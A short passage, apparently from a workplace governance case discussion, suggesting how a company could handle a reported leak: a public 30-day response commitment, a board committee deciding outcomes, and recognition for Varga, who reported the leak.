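To prevent this, the company could state publicly that the approving officer may hold back results and will answer serious questions within, say, 30 days. A board committee, rather than Holm's manager, could decide what happens if the answer is bad. The company wouldn't have to name anyone else, but it could still offer Varga a place on a separate list of roles, with a note that Varga had found and reported the leak.
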